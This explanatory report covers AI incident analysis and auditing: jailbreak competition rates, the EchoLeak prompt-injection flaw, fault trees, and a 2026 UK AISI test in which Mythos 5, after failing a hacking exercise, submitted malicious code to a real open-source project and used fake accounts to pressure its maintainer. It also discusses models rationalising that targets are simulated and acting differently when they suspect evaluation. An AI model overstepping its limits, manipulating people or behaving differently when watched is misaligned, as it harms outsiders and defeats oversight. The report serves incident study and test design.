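Besides its fixed benchmarks, Gray Swan runs public competitions to break models' safeguards. In the second half of November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts and succeeded 157,308 times, a rate of 2.8%. The rates for individual models ranged from 0.3% to 11.4%. Even at a 0.3% success rate, someone who tried 1,000 times would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, if each attempt were independent. Against persistent attackers, the number of attempts a company allows before it blocks a user may matter as much as the choice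 of model.

Reports from ordinary users can supply some of the severity information that these tests lack. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. A language model rated 40.7% of them as negligible, 38.1% as minor, 17.1% as significant and 3.4% as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. The complaints are unverified, and they can't be used to calculate an incident rate because nobody knows how many tasks the agents completed without trouble. People are more likely to post about a deleted database than a small annoyance, which probably makes the severe share too high.

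An analyst could still combine such a breakdown with a test rate and a usage figure, as long as the severity weights are open to challenge. With the weights from the self-driving study, the 121 severe complaints account for 34% of the total harm. If a severe incident counts for 500 points instead of 50, they account for 84%, and the result then depends mostly on which system causes the rare severe failures.

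## From one incident to its causes and a repeatable test

To decide what to repair or what to test next, engineers and auditors need to know why a particular incident happened, not just how often the system fails. Aviation investigators trace a crash back from the pilot's mistake to the conditions and management decisions behind it. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapted this approach to AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own using tools such as a web browser. A year later, the UK AI Security Institute investigated an incident in one of its own tests and published enough for outsiders to follow the work from the original event to a new test.

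### Three kinds of cause and the records each needs

Ezell and colleagues treat an incident as the end of a chain of causes that includes system factors and contextual factors. System factors are properties an agent has wherever people use it, such as its training, its standing instructions and the code that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors are specific to the task, such as an ambiguous user request, a broken tool or a web page containing an attacker's hidden instructions.

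The cause closest to the incident is a cognitive error, in which the agent fails to notice something, misunderstands it, chooses badly or carries out a sound plan badly. For example, a coding assistant adding card payments to a website might overlook existing code, fail to realise that subscribers pay repeatedly, build its own card form when a safer one is available, and leave out the error handling. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" only as a label for mistakes that an investigator can observe, and don't assume that agents think as people do.

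| Kind of cause | Records that help to identify it |
|---|---|
| System factors | Standing instructions, logs from the connecting code, system documentation, a list of changes in each version |
| Contextual factors | The user's requests, the material the agent read, and each tool's version, permissions and errors |
| Cognitive errors | The model's written reasoning, responses and actions |

The written reasoning can help with all three. To replay the incident, an investigator also needs the exact model version and settings such as the random seed.

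Without these records, an investigation can establish little about an incident's cause. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a workplace assistant, that let a malicious email extract confidential data without the user doing anything. From public information, Ezell and colleagues could tell that Copilot's filters had missed the instructions hidden in the email, but not whether the model had mistaken them for the user's or had recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. Fixing the first fault would mean teaching the model to tell its sources apart, while fixing the second would mean teaching it to refuse malicious instructions.

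Even complete records are not always enough to identify an incident's cause. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI had full access to its system, but could only suggest that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have combined to cause the problem.

### The July 2026 incident

In late July 2026, the institute was testing how well AI models could hack by setting them capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving the research systems on July 28. The technical report, which Willison (2026) quotes, counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 122 runs.

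*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines the worst run. Anthropic's Mythos 5 had failed to get into the network, so it turned to a real open-source project unrelated to the test. It submitted a malicious change to the project's code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused the change, and the institute has found no resulting harm, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The AI Incident Database's editors would probably call this a near harm, because a person outside the system prevented the harm.

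Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%), so the behavior was not a one-off. With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%.

The institute's own choices contributed to the incident. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the institute deliberately gave the models internet access and switched off their safeguards against hacking, and that it didn't tell them to stay off the internet. Cyber Daily adds that the institute set up the tasks incorrectly, with no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more transgressive ideas. The testers also hadn't thought it necessary to tell models with alignment training not to manipulate people.

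### A fault tree for the incident

A fault tree starts from the bad outcome and works backwards through the conditions that produced it. At each branch, either all the conditions must hold or any one of them is enough. Here is a small one for the July incident:

- An agent takes harmful action against an outsider. This requires A, B and C together.
  - A: The agent attempts it. Either of these is enough:
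    - it wrongly concludes that the outsider is part of the exercise
    - it goes ahead without considering the harm, or despite recognising it
  - B: The attempt can reach the outsider. Both of these must hold:
    - the test has open internet access
    - no filter blocks the attempt
  - C: Nobody stops the agent in time.

The faulty task and the missing instruction are hard to place in the tree. They probably made an attempt more likely, but an agent could attack an outsider without either, and many runs with both ended without incident.

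The tree helps show who can fix what. The institute could block B and C itself, and iTnews reports that the institute is adding finer network controls and real-time monitoring. Only Anthropic can retrain the model to make A less likely.

It also gives a rough way to estimate how much each fix would help. In July almost nothing blocked attempts to reach the internet, so the incident rate was close to the attempt rate of 21%. If filters had blocked 95% of attempts and monitors had caught 80% of the rest, the incident rate would have been 0.21 × 0.05 × 0.2, or about one run in 480.

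That multiplication is valid only if the safeguards fail independently, and they may not. A monitor often reads the model's written reasoning, so the mistake that starts an attack can also keep the monitor from flagging it. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an earlier incident in which Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's bad reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

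### Replaying the run

On a long task, the software running a model regularly replaces the older part of the record with a summary, a process called compaction. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious change, edited it, and let the model continue from there for up to 50 turns. A simulator with no internet access generated the response to every command.

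The edits were clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person and had no connection to the exercise. The researchers tested nine levels, from 0 to 16 clarifications in steps of two, with 25 runs at each level, or 225 per model. They chose the clarifications at random at each level. This shows what happens as evidence accumulates, but not which piece of evidence matters. Testing each clarification alone, at 25 runs each, would have taken another 400 runs per model and shown nothing about combinations.

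The replays also can't show how much, if at all, misleading wording contributed to the incident. The original summary used words like "persona" for real people, but the researchers replaced these with neutral words in every version, including the one with no clarifications.

With all 16 clarifications in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every observed run. After the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model still continued in 3 of 25 runs. This is partly excusable because the summary's list of next steps still included the attack, which contradicted the new section. Developers also normally put such a prohibition in the model's main instructions, where it might have worked better. Even so, a model that finds conflicting notes about whether it may attack a stranger should stop.

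The researchers also questioned the model directly at the same point in the task. After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it attacked anyway when it resumed the task. Five of the six other models in the main comparison showed the same gap between answers and behaviour. The sixth, Claude Opus 5.5, didn't attack. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

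Mythos 5 could give the right answer when asked and still do the wrong thing, which looks more like a failure of decision-making than a misunderstanding. If it had simply misunderstood who the maintainer was, better information should have stopped it.

Its explanations support this. Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. The most common was that the project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers have such files. Mythos 5 sometimes argued that dates in 2026 proved the environment was fake, although the year was 2026. It also argued that the exercise must have a solution, so the maintainer must be part of the exercise. This argument was circular, and its premise was doubtful because the institute had set up the task without an apparent solution.

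All the invalid arguments favoured continuing, which the researchers take as evidence of "motivated reasoning". Part of this pattern could come from how they marked the answers, because a poor argument is easier to overlook when its conclusion is true. In a more convincing experiment, the researchers questioned Mythos 5 after every turn of 25 replays and found that it increasingly described the maintainer as simulated, even though the new evidence mostly pointed the other way. A separate model reviewed what Mythos 5 had seen during those turns and judged that the new evidence pointed against any link between the maintainer and the test in 18 runs, pointed neither way in six, and supported a link in only one.

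The researchers suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish a task. That would be the system factor at the start of the chain, but it remains a hypothesis because they had no detailed information about Mythos 5's training. They also relied heavily on the model's written reasoning, which may not reflect what produced its behaviour.

### Anthropic's parallel assessment

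Anthropic published its own assessment on the same day, October 23. The two organisations had worked from the same transcripts and discussed their findings. Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, reports that Anthropic called the conduct severe.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between Anthropic and the institute over whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they were aware of being evaluated. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't separate the two explanations, because the newer Anthropic models suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 did. Anthropic knows far more about the training, but it has an obvious interest in crediting it. The institute has some interest in drawing attention to the model and away from its own faulty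 setup. It is sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review, which should help with both problems.

An investigator should also check whether the incident was the only one. The institute scanned about 40,000 old transcripts, but such a search can easily miss something. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into real systems during tests. Anthropic found three of them by scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts, but had left out a batch that also had internet access and contained the fourth. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, sent 9.2 million of them for closer review, and found no other case as serious.

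### Turning the cause into a test

By September 28, two months after the incident, UK AISI had a repeatable test for this kind of failure. Its paper *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes how the institute tested OpenAI's new model before public release.

The auditor first writes down the conditions that triggered the incident. Here they were a hacking exercise with a clearly permitted target, a summary of earlier failed attempts, and an outsider whose project seemed to offer another way in. Replaying the original transcript would test only that one scenario, and a developer could correct the model's behavior there while leaving the underlying fault in place.

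An auditor can deal with this by testing variants of the incident. The AI Incident Database uses "variant" for real events that repeat a known failure, but an auditor can also invent them before they happen. Järviniemi and colleagues used software to write 100 scenarios and ran them in Petri, the automated auditing tool, so nothing touched the real internet. The scenarios should vary both details that ought to make no difference, such as the project's name, and details that might be causes. For example, giving half of them a workable solution would show how much the faulty task mattered in July. A few scenarios should allow the model to approach an outsider, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score. The auditor should also keep some variants secret so that nobody can train on them.

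The method also works for more ordinary failures. An auditor could build a test from Sullivan & Cromwell's court filing by asking legal software for precedents in different areas of law, including some where no suitable case exists. The software would pass a run if every case it cited was real and supported the point.

The auditor has to fix the pass criterion before seeing any results. The institute's test tracks five stages: investigating an outsider, developing an attack, creating a fake identity, influencing a human reviewer, and trying to deliver malicious code. The first two have no effect outside the exercise. These are the results for the last stage:

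| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have a perfect score, but they should not get the same grade. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5 sometimes developed attacks, and it stopped mainly because of practical obstacles. A more capable model with the same tendencies might overcome them. It would be better to fail any run that reached the third stage than to wait for an attempted delivery. The auditor should also report separately how many runs ended only because of practical obstacles.

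Opus 4.8's 8% is probably too low because in 153 of its 200 runs the model used up the space available for its text before the test was over. An auditor should count such runs as incomplete, not as passes.

Claude Opus 5 was the auditor in every scenario and the judge that classified the results, including its own. A person should also check the classifications by reading at least a random sample of transcripts, particularly those of models related to the judge.

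### How many runs a test needs

If a model fails in 1% of runs, the chance of a clean run is 0.99, and the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is 0.99ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the auditor needs 0.99ⁿ to be no more than 0.05:

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99) = 298.1

So the test needs 299 runs. The requirement grows quickly for rarer failures.

| True failure rate | Runs for a 95% chance of at least one failure |
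|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The same calculation in reverse gives the rule of three. After 300 runs without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or just under 1%. That may be low enough for a tool that drafts meeting notes, but an agent that does a million tasks a year would fail 10,000 times at a 1% rate.

Small tests can easily make a model look safer than it is. Mythos 5.1 attempted delivery once in 300 runs. If that is its true rate, a test of 100 runs would have a 72% chance of finding no attempts.

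One failure also raises the number of runs needed to show that the failure rate is below 1%, from 299 to 473. An auditor who planned 299 runs, saw a failure and then kept going until the figures looked acceptable would be giving the model extra chances to pass. The auditor should choose the stopping rule in advance. UK AISI has released a free tool, optstop, that continues testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough.

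All these figures assume that runs are independent, but repeated runs of the same scenario are not. Opus 5.5's 300 runs covered 100 scenarios, with three attempts at each. If the model always does the same thing in a given scenario, the second and third attempts add no information, and the upper limit is about 3% instead of 1%. New scenarios therefore usually add more information than extra repetitions.

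### Whether test runs resemble real use

The arithmetic applies to the population the runs came from. Extending it to customers assumes that the test scenarios resemble real tasks and that the model behaves the same way in both. If either assumption is false, extra runs cannot correct the error.

A model may behave better than usual when it suspects it is being tested, as Claude Fable 5.2 did in the cheating experiments. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked afterwards, it identified the test's purpose 45% of the time.

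A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may behave worse than usual, since it may assume that nobody can get hurt. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that the responses to its commands were fabricated, so its 32% could overstate what it would do on the real internet. But in July, Mythos 5 also described its target as simulated, when the target was real. In 0.76% of internal deployment traffic, OpenAI has found models reasoning that they were in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model says the situation is simulated.

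Transluce, a research group, also found in August 2026 that models adapt to who seems to be asking. Suppose a model never fails with experts but fails in 4% of conversations with beginners, and a quarter of its users are beginners. Its overall failure rate is 1%, yet 300 test conversations written in an expert's voice would show no failures. An auditor can reduce this problem by writing test users who match the real mix of customers. To show that the rate is below 1% for beginners and experts separately, the auditor would need about 300 test conversations without a failure for each group.

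### Flaws reported before anyone is hurt

Auditors can also use reports of flaws that haven't yet caused an incident. Security researchers routinely report weaknesses before anyone has exploited them, and *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) argues for doing the same with general-purpose AI. It proposes standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes that protect researchers legally, and a shared system for sending reports to everyone affected. The shared system matters because an attack that works on one company's model often works on others.

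A flaw report can be a better starting point for a test than a news story, because the person who found the flaw usually knows how to reproduce it. For example, researchers reported the EchoLeak flaw and Microsoft fixed it. Microsoft can now rerun the original attack, with variants, after every update to check that the fix still works. Outsiders would struggle to do this because, as Ezell and colleagues note, the emails that can trigger the failure are not well described publicly. Publishing them in full would help attackers, so a developer might share them privately with its auditor.

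A flaw report shows that a failure can happen, but rarely how often. The person who found the failure may have triggered it on the first attempt or the five-thousandth. Running the test a few hundred times on ordinary tasks, and again with someone actively trying to cause the failure, would give the developer a failure rate for each condition.

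## Using incident evidence in design, development and deployment decisions

A team still planning a product has nothing to test, but it can find out what went wrong with similar products. Searching an incident database by keyword works badly for this because a report of a relevant incident may share few words with the product's description. For example, a flaw that let strangers read chatbot users' private conversations is a useful warning for anyone building a digital wallet, though a news story about it may not mention wallets.

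### Design: matching a planned product to past incidents

Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *RiskLens*, describe a system that ranks past incidents by their relevance to a planned product. It uses 2,034 incidents from AIAAIC and 10,443 products from Product Hunt, a website where companies launch new products. A language model, GPT-4o, first describes every product and incident with the same eight features, including the type of technology, the field of use and the intended users. The system then calculates a relevance score:

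score = σ(β₁m₁ + … + β₈m₈ + β × text similarity + b)

Each *m* is 1 if the product and the incident match on that feature and 0 if they don't. The weights (β) set how much each match counts, *b* is a constant, and σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. Technology has the largest weight, 1.178, so a match on it would raise a score from 0.50 to 0.76. A match on how people interact with the product has a weight of 0.489 and would raise it only to 0.62.

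The researchers had GPT-4o rate the relevance of 50,000 product–incident pairs and used most of them to train the weights. They then tested RiskLens against a simpler system that ranks incidents by text similarity alone, using 50 products that weren't in the training data. GPT-4o compared the two systems' top five suggestions without being told which system had made them, and preferred RiskLens in 212 of 246 comparisons (86.2%). For an email marketing tool, RiskLens suggested a case where researchers had used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails, while the simpler system suggested one where Amazon's Alexa had proposed a dangerous challenge to a user. On products from the following twenty months, GPT-4o preferred RiskLens in 128 of 150 comparisons (85.3%).

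GPT-4o rated the training pairs and also judged the results, so RiskLens had learned to pick what GPT-4o rates as relevant. One of the researchers also judged 50 comparisons by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of them, which is some reassurance. A better test would be checking whether products later have the failures RiskLens flagged, but nobody has done this yet.

In a separate study, 21 people with AI experience planned a risk assessment, used RiskLens and revised their plans. They rated the revised plans higher on all 11 measures, but there was no control group, and a second attempt might have improved the plans even without RiskLens. The participants' criticisms were probably more valuable than their ratings. They wanted the system to consider vulnerable groups, local law and a product's existing safeguards, so Tang and colleagues added 13 features. GPT-4o then rated RiskLens better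 in 91.4% of comparisons, but it used a new marking scheme based on the participants' comments, so this figure can't be compared directly with the earlier 86.2%.

A designer looking at a suggested incident can ask what allowed the failure, whether the same conditions exist in the new product, and what would prevent a repeat. Even a poor match can help, because if a safeguard makes the incident irrelevant, the team learns that the product depends on that safeguard.

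### Risks that model documentation leaves out

Many teams build on models published by others and would look for a model's risks in its model card, which describes what the model does and where it fails. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) collected 461,181 model cards from Hugging Face in July 2024 for *The AI Model Risk Catalog*. Only 14% had a section on risks, down from 17% in 2022. About 85% of those sections had no substantive content, mostly because the developer had left the template blank.

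The remaining cards contained 37,401 mentions of risks, which the researchers reduced to 2,863 distinct risks for their catalogue. They also compared all the mentions with 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database.

| Type of risk | Share of developers' mentions | Share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| System failures and limitations | 37% | 24% |
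| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 2% |

The gap between the risks developers mention and the incidents that occur is largest for malicious use. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation make up 15% of incidents. When developers do mention misuse, their descriptions can be too vague to help. For example, the risk listed in one entry for a text-to-video model is that it "outputs realistic faces", which suggests deepfake fraud but gives a designer little to act on.

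Part of the gap comes from comparing different things. Hugging Face hosts many specialised models, and one that sorts medical images is no use to a scammer. The percentages also count copied risk sections each time, so a few popular cards have a lot of influence. Still, a team that read only the model card would seldom find anything about misuse, and searching past incidents is an easy way to find what the card leaves out.

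### Development: from an incident to a requirement

An incident leads to a product change only if someone turns it into a task for a particular person. Air Canada's chatbot, for example, told a customer he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow. A tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him about C$812 and rejected its argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A team at another airline could write a requirement about the outcome even if it did not know the technical cause.

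| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Incident | A chatbot gave a customer a false refund rule, and the airline had to pay |
| Requirement | Refund answers must agree with the current published policy and link to it; if the policy doesn't cover a question, the chatbot passes it to a member of staff |
| Owner | The manager of the chatbot, who can switch off refund answers without asking permission |
| Test | Refund questions in varied wording, including some that the policy doesn't cover; an answer fails if it contradicts the policy or adds to it |
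| When to repeat the test | After any change to the model, its instructions or the refund policy |

A requirement that "the chatbot must be accurate" would be too vague to test. Banning one false sentence about bereavement fares would not prevent the chatbot from producing other false rules.

The owner needs authority over the product and a way to hear about problems. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* draws on the work of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who treats accidents as failures of control, in which a safety rule was missing or unenforced, or information about problems was absent, wrong or late. If the airline's fares team changes the refund policy without telling the chatbot's manager, the chatbot may give wrong answers even though its software hasn't changed.

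Lawyers may want to keep an incident out of engineers' files because of liability. If so, the requirement that resulted from it should at least state its purpose, because an engineer who doesn't know why a requirement exists may later remove it to make a chatbot faster or friendlier.

### Deployment: release gates, restriction and withdrawal

A release gate is a condition that a product must meet before more people can use it. In a staged release, the company gives a small group of users access first and adds more as evidence accumulates. The company can later restrict the product by removing a feature or limiting where people can use it, or withdraw it.

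Suppose the airline decides to tolerate at most one wrong refund answer per 1,000 refund conversations. The figures below are illustrative.

| Evidence | Decision |
|---|---|
| Any wrong answer in 2,995 test conversations | Hold the release, fix the fault and test again with new questions |
| No wrong answer in 2,995 test conversations | Release to 5% of customers |
| Fewer than eight wrong answers in the first 3,000 live conversations | Release to everyone, then check a random 3,000 conversations each month |
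| Eight or more wrong answers in any 3,000 live conversations | Restrict: send refund questions to staff and keep the rest of the chatbot running |
| A wrong answer causes harm that money can't repair | Restrict at once, whatever the error rate |
| Another company's chatbot, built on the same model, invents a policy | Repeat the test within a week |
| The fault returns after a fix, or engineers can't isolate the faulty part | Withdraw the whole chatbot |
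| Engineers find and fix the cause, and the chatbot passes a new test | Return to the 5% stage |

If the error rate were exactly at the tolerated level, a sample of 3,000 conversations would contain three wrong answers on average, and eight or more only about 1% of the time. If the error rate tripled, a monthly sample would contain eight or more about two thirds of the time. A limit of eight therefore causes few false alarms, but the airline could miss a serious deterioration for a month or two.

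The first gate would hold back many acceptable chatbots. Even one with half the tolerated error rate would pass only 22% of the time. If the airline instead ran 10,000 test conversations and allowed up to four wrong answers, the same chatbot would pass 44% of the time, and customers would be slightly better protected. The larger test would cost more to run.

A restriction should come with conditions for ending it. In 2023 a data breach exposed ChatGPT users' conversations and payment information. Italy's data protection authority temporarily stopped OpenAI from processing Italian users' data and gave it 20 days to report what it had done about the problems. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, fixed several of the violations and then restored the service. The technology site CNET's response to errors in its AI-written articles was less clear. It told staff in January that it would stop using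 AI to generate articles, but by February it was reportedly preparing to use the tool again.

Withdrawing a system can take much longer. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) examines 40 campaigns for organisations to abandon harmful systems. Twenty-four of the systems (60%) had been abandoned by the time of writing, most of them only after deployment. The researchers chose varied and well-documented cases, so that percentage doesn't show how often such campaigns succeed in general.

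Arkansas introduced an algorithm that cut the hours of home care for many disabled people. One of them, whose cut nobody in the state could explain, asked the state to turn off the algorithm and return to assessments by a person. Officials resisted, and the state abandoned the algorithm three years later, after a court had invalidated it. A rule agreed in advance could have required the state to suspend the algorithm as soon as officials couldn't explain a cut. Arkansas had an older method to return to, but an organisation without one has a strong reason to keep a bad system running, so it should plan a replacement before release.

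Some disputes over a system would continue however low its error rate. Johnson and colleagues point out that critics of predictive policing often object to the systems' existence, not just to their mistakes. A decision table helps only people who already agree that the system would be acceptable if it worked.

### What organisations do after an incident

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* examines public responses to incidents using 9,705 entries from the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor, with one news article for each entry. The researchers used a language model to identify actions taken after each incident. It found none in 2,803 articles. They then used it to classify 6,893 of the remaining articles, with up to five of 32 labels for each. The ranges below cover the three databases.

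| Response | Share of classified entries |
|---|---|
| Legal or regulatory action | 33.5–44.6% |
| Investigation of the incident | 30.1–42.8% |
| Restriction of the system or its use | 19.5–25.2% |
| Compensation and other financial or market measures | 12.6–15.8% |
| Denial or avoidance | 3.3–4.4% |

These figures reflect what the news covers. Lawsuits are public, but news outlets rarely report that an engineer has retrained a model. Denial is probably more common than the table shows because a company can avoid responsibility by staying silent. The classification also doesn't distinguish announced actions from completed ones. The researchers didn't measure whether any response worked, so a company can't use the table to decide which response to choose.

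Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must disclose in their filings any risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies involved in AI incidents and sorted the incidents and the disclosed risks into the same 24 types. They could compare filings from before and after the event for 1,901 incidents.

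In half of these cases (950), the company did not disclose that type of risk either before the incident or in its next filing. In 845 cases it disclosed the risk both times, and in 99 only afterwards. The filings disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as a crash involving driver-assistance software, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. Only 23 incidents (1%) led a company to add text about the particular technology, product or harm involved.

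The share of incidents with no matching disclosure fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Companies are evidently warning investors about more kinds of AI risk, but seldom because of one of their own incidents. Even a general warning about AI errors can count as a match. However, a company may fix a fault without telling investors, and a single incident may be too small to matter to a firm of Alphabet's size.

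Some companies did change or withdraw products. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles after its October 2023 accident. Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. Allmendinger and colleagues attribute changes like these to pressure from regulators, courts or the press rather than to the disclosures.

### Whether audits change products

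The best-known evidence that an audit can change products comes from facial analysis. In May 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how well commercial software from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ identified people's gender from photographs. They published the results in 2018 as the Gender Shades study. A second audit, conducted in August 2018 and published in 2019, repeated the tests and added two companies.

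| Company | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap between best and worst group, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Amazon | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 points |
| Kairos | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 points |

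All three audited companies released new versions within seven months of the audit. Darker-skinned women gained most from the updates, with IBM's error rate for them falling from 34.7% to 17.0%, but they still had the highest error rate at every company in 2018. The auditors had given several competitors private notice before naming them all at once, which probably put pressure on each company to keep up with the others.

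Amazon and Kairos still had large gaps, which suggests that the audit caused at least some of the improvement. The evidence isn't conclusive, because nobody knows how their products performed in 2017. Results can also depend heavily on the scoring rule. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, but it counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident.

The improvement may have been limited to what the auditors measured. *Saving Face* (2020) reports that Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest gaps on gender classification, the task for which auditors had publicly criticised them. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms in 2019, many were still far more likely to mistake one Black or Asian person for another than to confuse two white people.

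*Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) recounts that Twitter acknowledged bias in its image-cropping algorithm and stopped using it for most previews. Showing the full image instead removed the cropping problem. Meta's problem with housing ads was harder to solve because it couldn't simply stop choosing who saw them.

Journalists, civil-rights auditors and academics had shown that Meta's software could deliver ads unevenly by race and gender even when advertisers had not asked for this. Under a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Meta agreed to bring each housing ad's audience closer to the mix of people eligible to see it. The remaining difference is called the variance. If men make up half of the eligible audience but receive 40% of an ad's views, the variance is 10%. Among ads with at least 1,000 views, 91.7% must have a gender variance of no more than 10%.

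Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, ran pairs of identical ads, one with Meta's new system and one without it. The system reduced the variance but also raised the cost of reaching each person, so fewer people saw the ad for the same budget. For example, if an ad reaches 6,000 women and 4,000 men from an evenly split audience, showing it to 4,000 of each would remove the imbalance, but 2,000 fewer women would see the ad and no additional men would.

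The official reviewer had little chance of noticing this, because it receives no information on costs and runs no test ads. Meta proposes and pays the reviewer, subject to the Justice Department's consent, and supplies the figures the reviewer uses to check the variance. Imana and colleagues also tried dividing an ad's budget between groups, which reached more people in every group and cost advertisers less than Meta's method. The original investigations clearly helped to change the product, but another outside audit was needed to find out whether the change was a good one.

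### Preparing for the last failure

Companies that study past incidents could prepare for old risks and miss new ones, because products change quickly. In the RiskLens data, autonomous agents made up 1% of the products listed up to October 2024 and 18% of those added later. Designers working on agents in late 2024 would have found few earlier agent incidents to learn from.

Incident data also underrepresents slow harms. Rao and colleagues found that socioeconomic and environmental harms account for 18% of the risks in researchers' published lists but only 4% of recorded incidents. A design review based only on incidents would give these harms too little attention, so the team should also consult such lists and ask what the product can do that earlier products couldn't.

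But the same kinds of failure keep happening. In 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. Lawyers in Utah and California later made the same mistake, as did Sullivan & Cromwell in 2026. A firm that had prepared for a repeat of the New York case would have been ready for the later ones. Past incidents are also more useful when a team looks for a shared cause instead of a similar product, as in the example of the wallet and the chatbot.

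### Counting harms without benefits

Incident databases don't record the accidents that a system prevented. Suppose hospital software misses 8 of every 1,000 urgent cases and nurses working without it miss 12. Over 100,000 urgent cases, the software would miss 800, which journalists could write about, and prevent 400 misses that would go unrecorded. A hospital that withdrew the software because of the 800 misses would make its patients less safe.

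Anyone deciding whether to restrict or withdraw a system should therefore estimate what would happen without it. If the airline's staff gave wrong refund answers in 5 of every 1,000 conversations, sending customers to them because the chatbot's rate had reached 3 in 1,000 would give customers more wrong answers. The airline might do better to keep the chatbot running while engineers fixed it, and to train the staff.

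This argument has limits. The company often supplies the evidence of benefits and has a reason to exaggerate them. The people who benefit may also not be the people who are harmed. Any money the Arkansas algorithm saved the state did not help someone who had lost hours of care. And saving recruiters time doesn't excuse a hiring tool that discriminates unlawfully.

Audits should measure a system's benefits as well as its harms, and record who receives those benefits. The Meta settlement limited the imbalance in each ad's audience but set no minimum for how many people an ad should reach. A minimum would have prevented Meta from meeting the terms by showing housing ads to fewer people.
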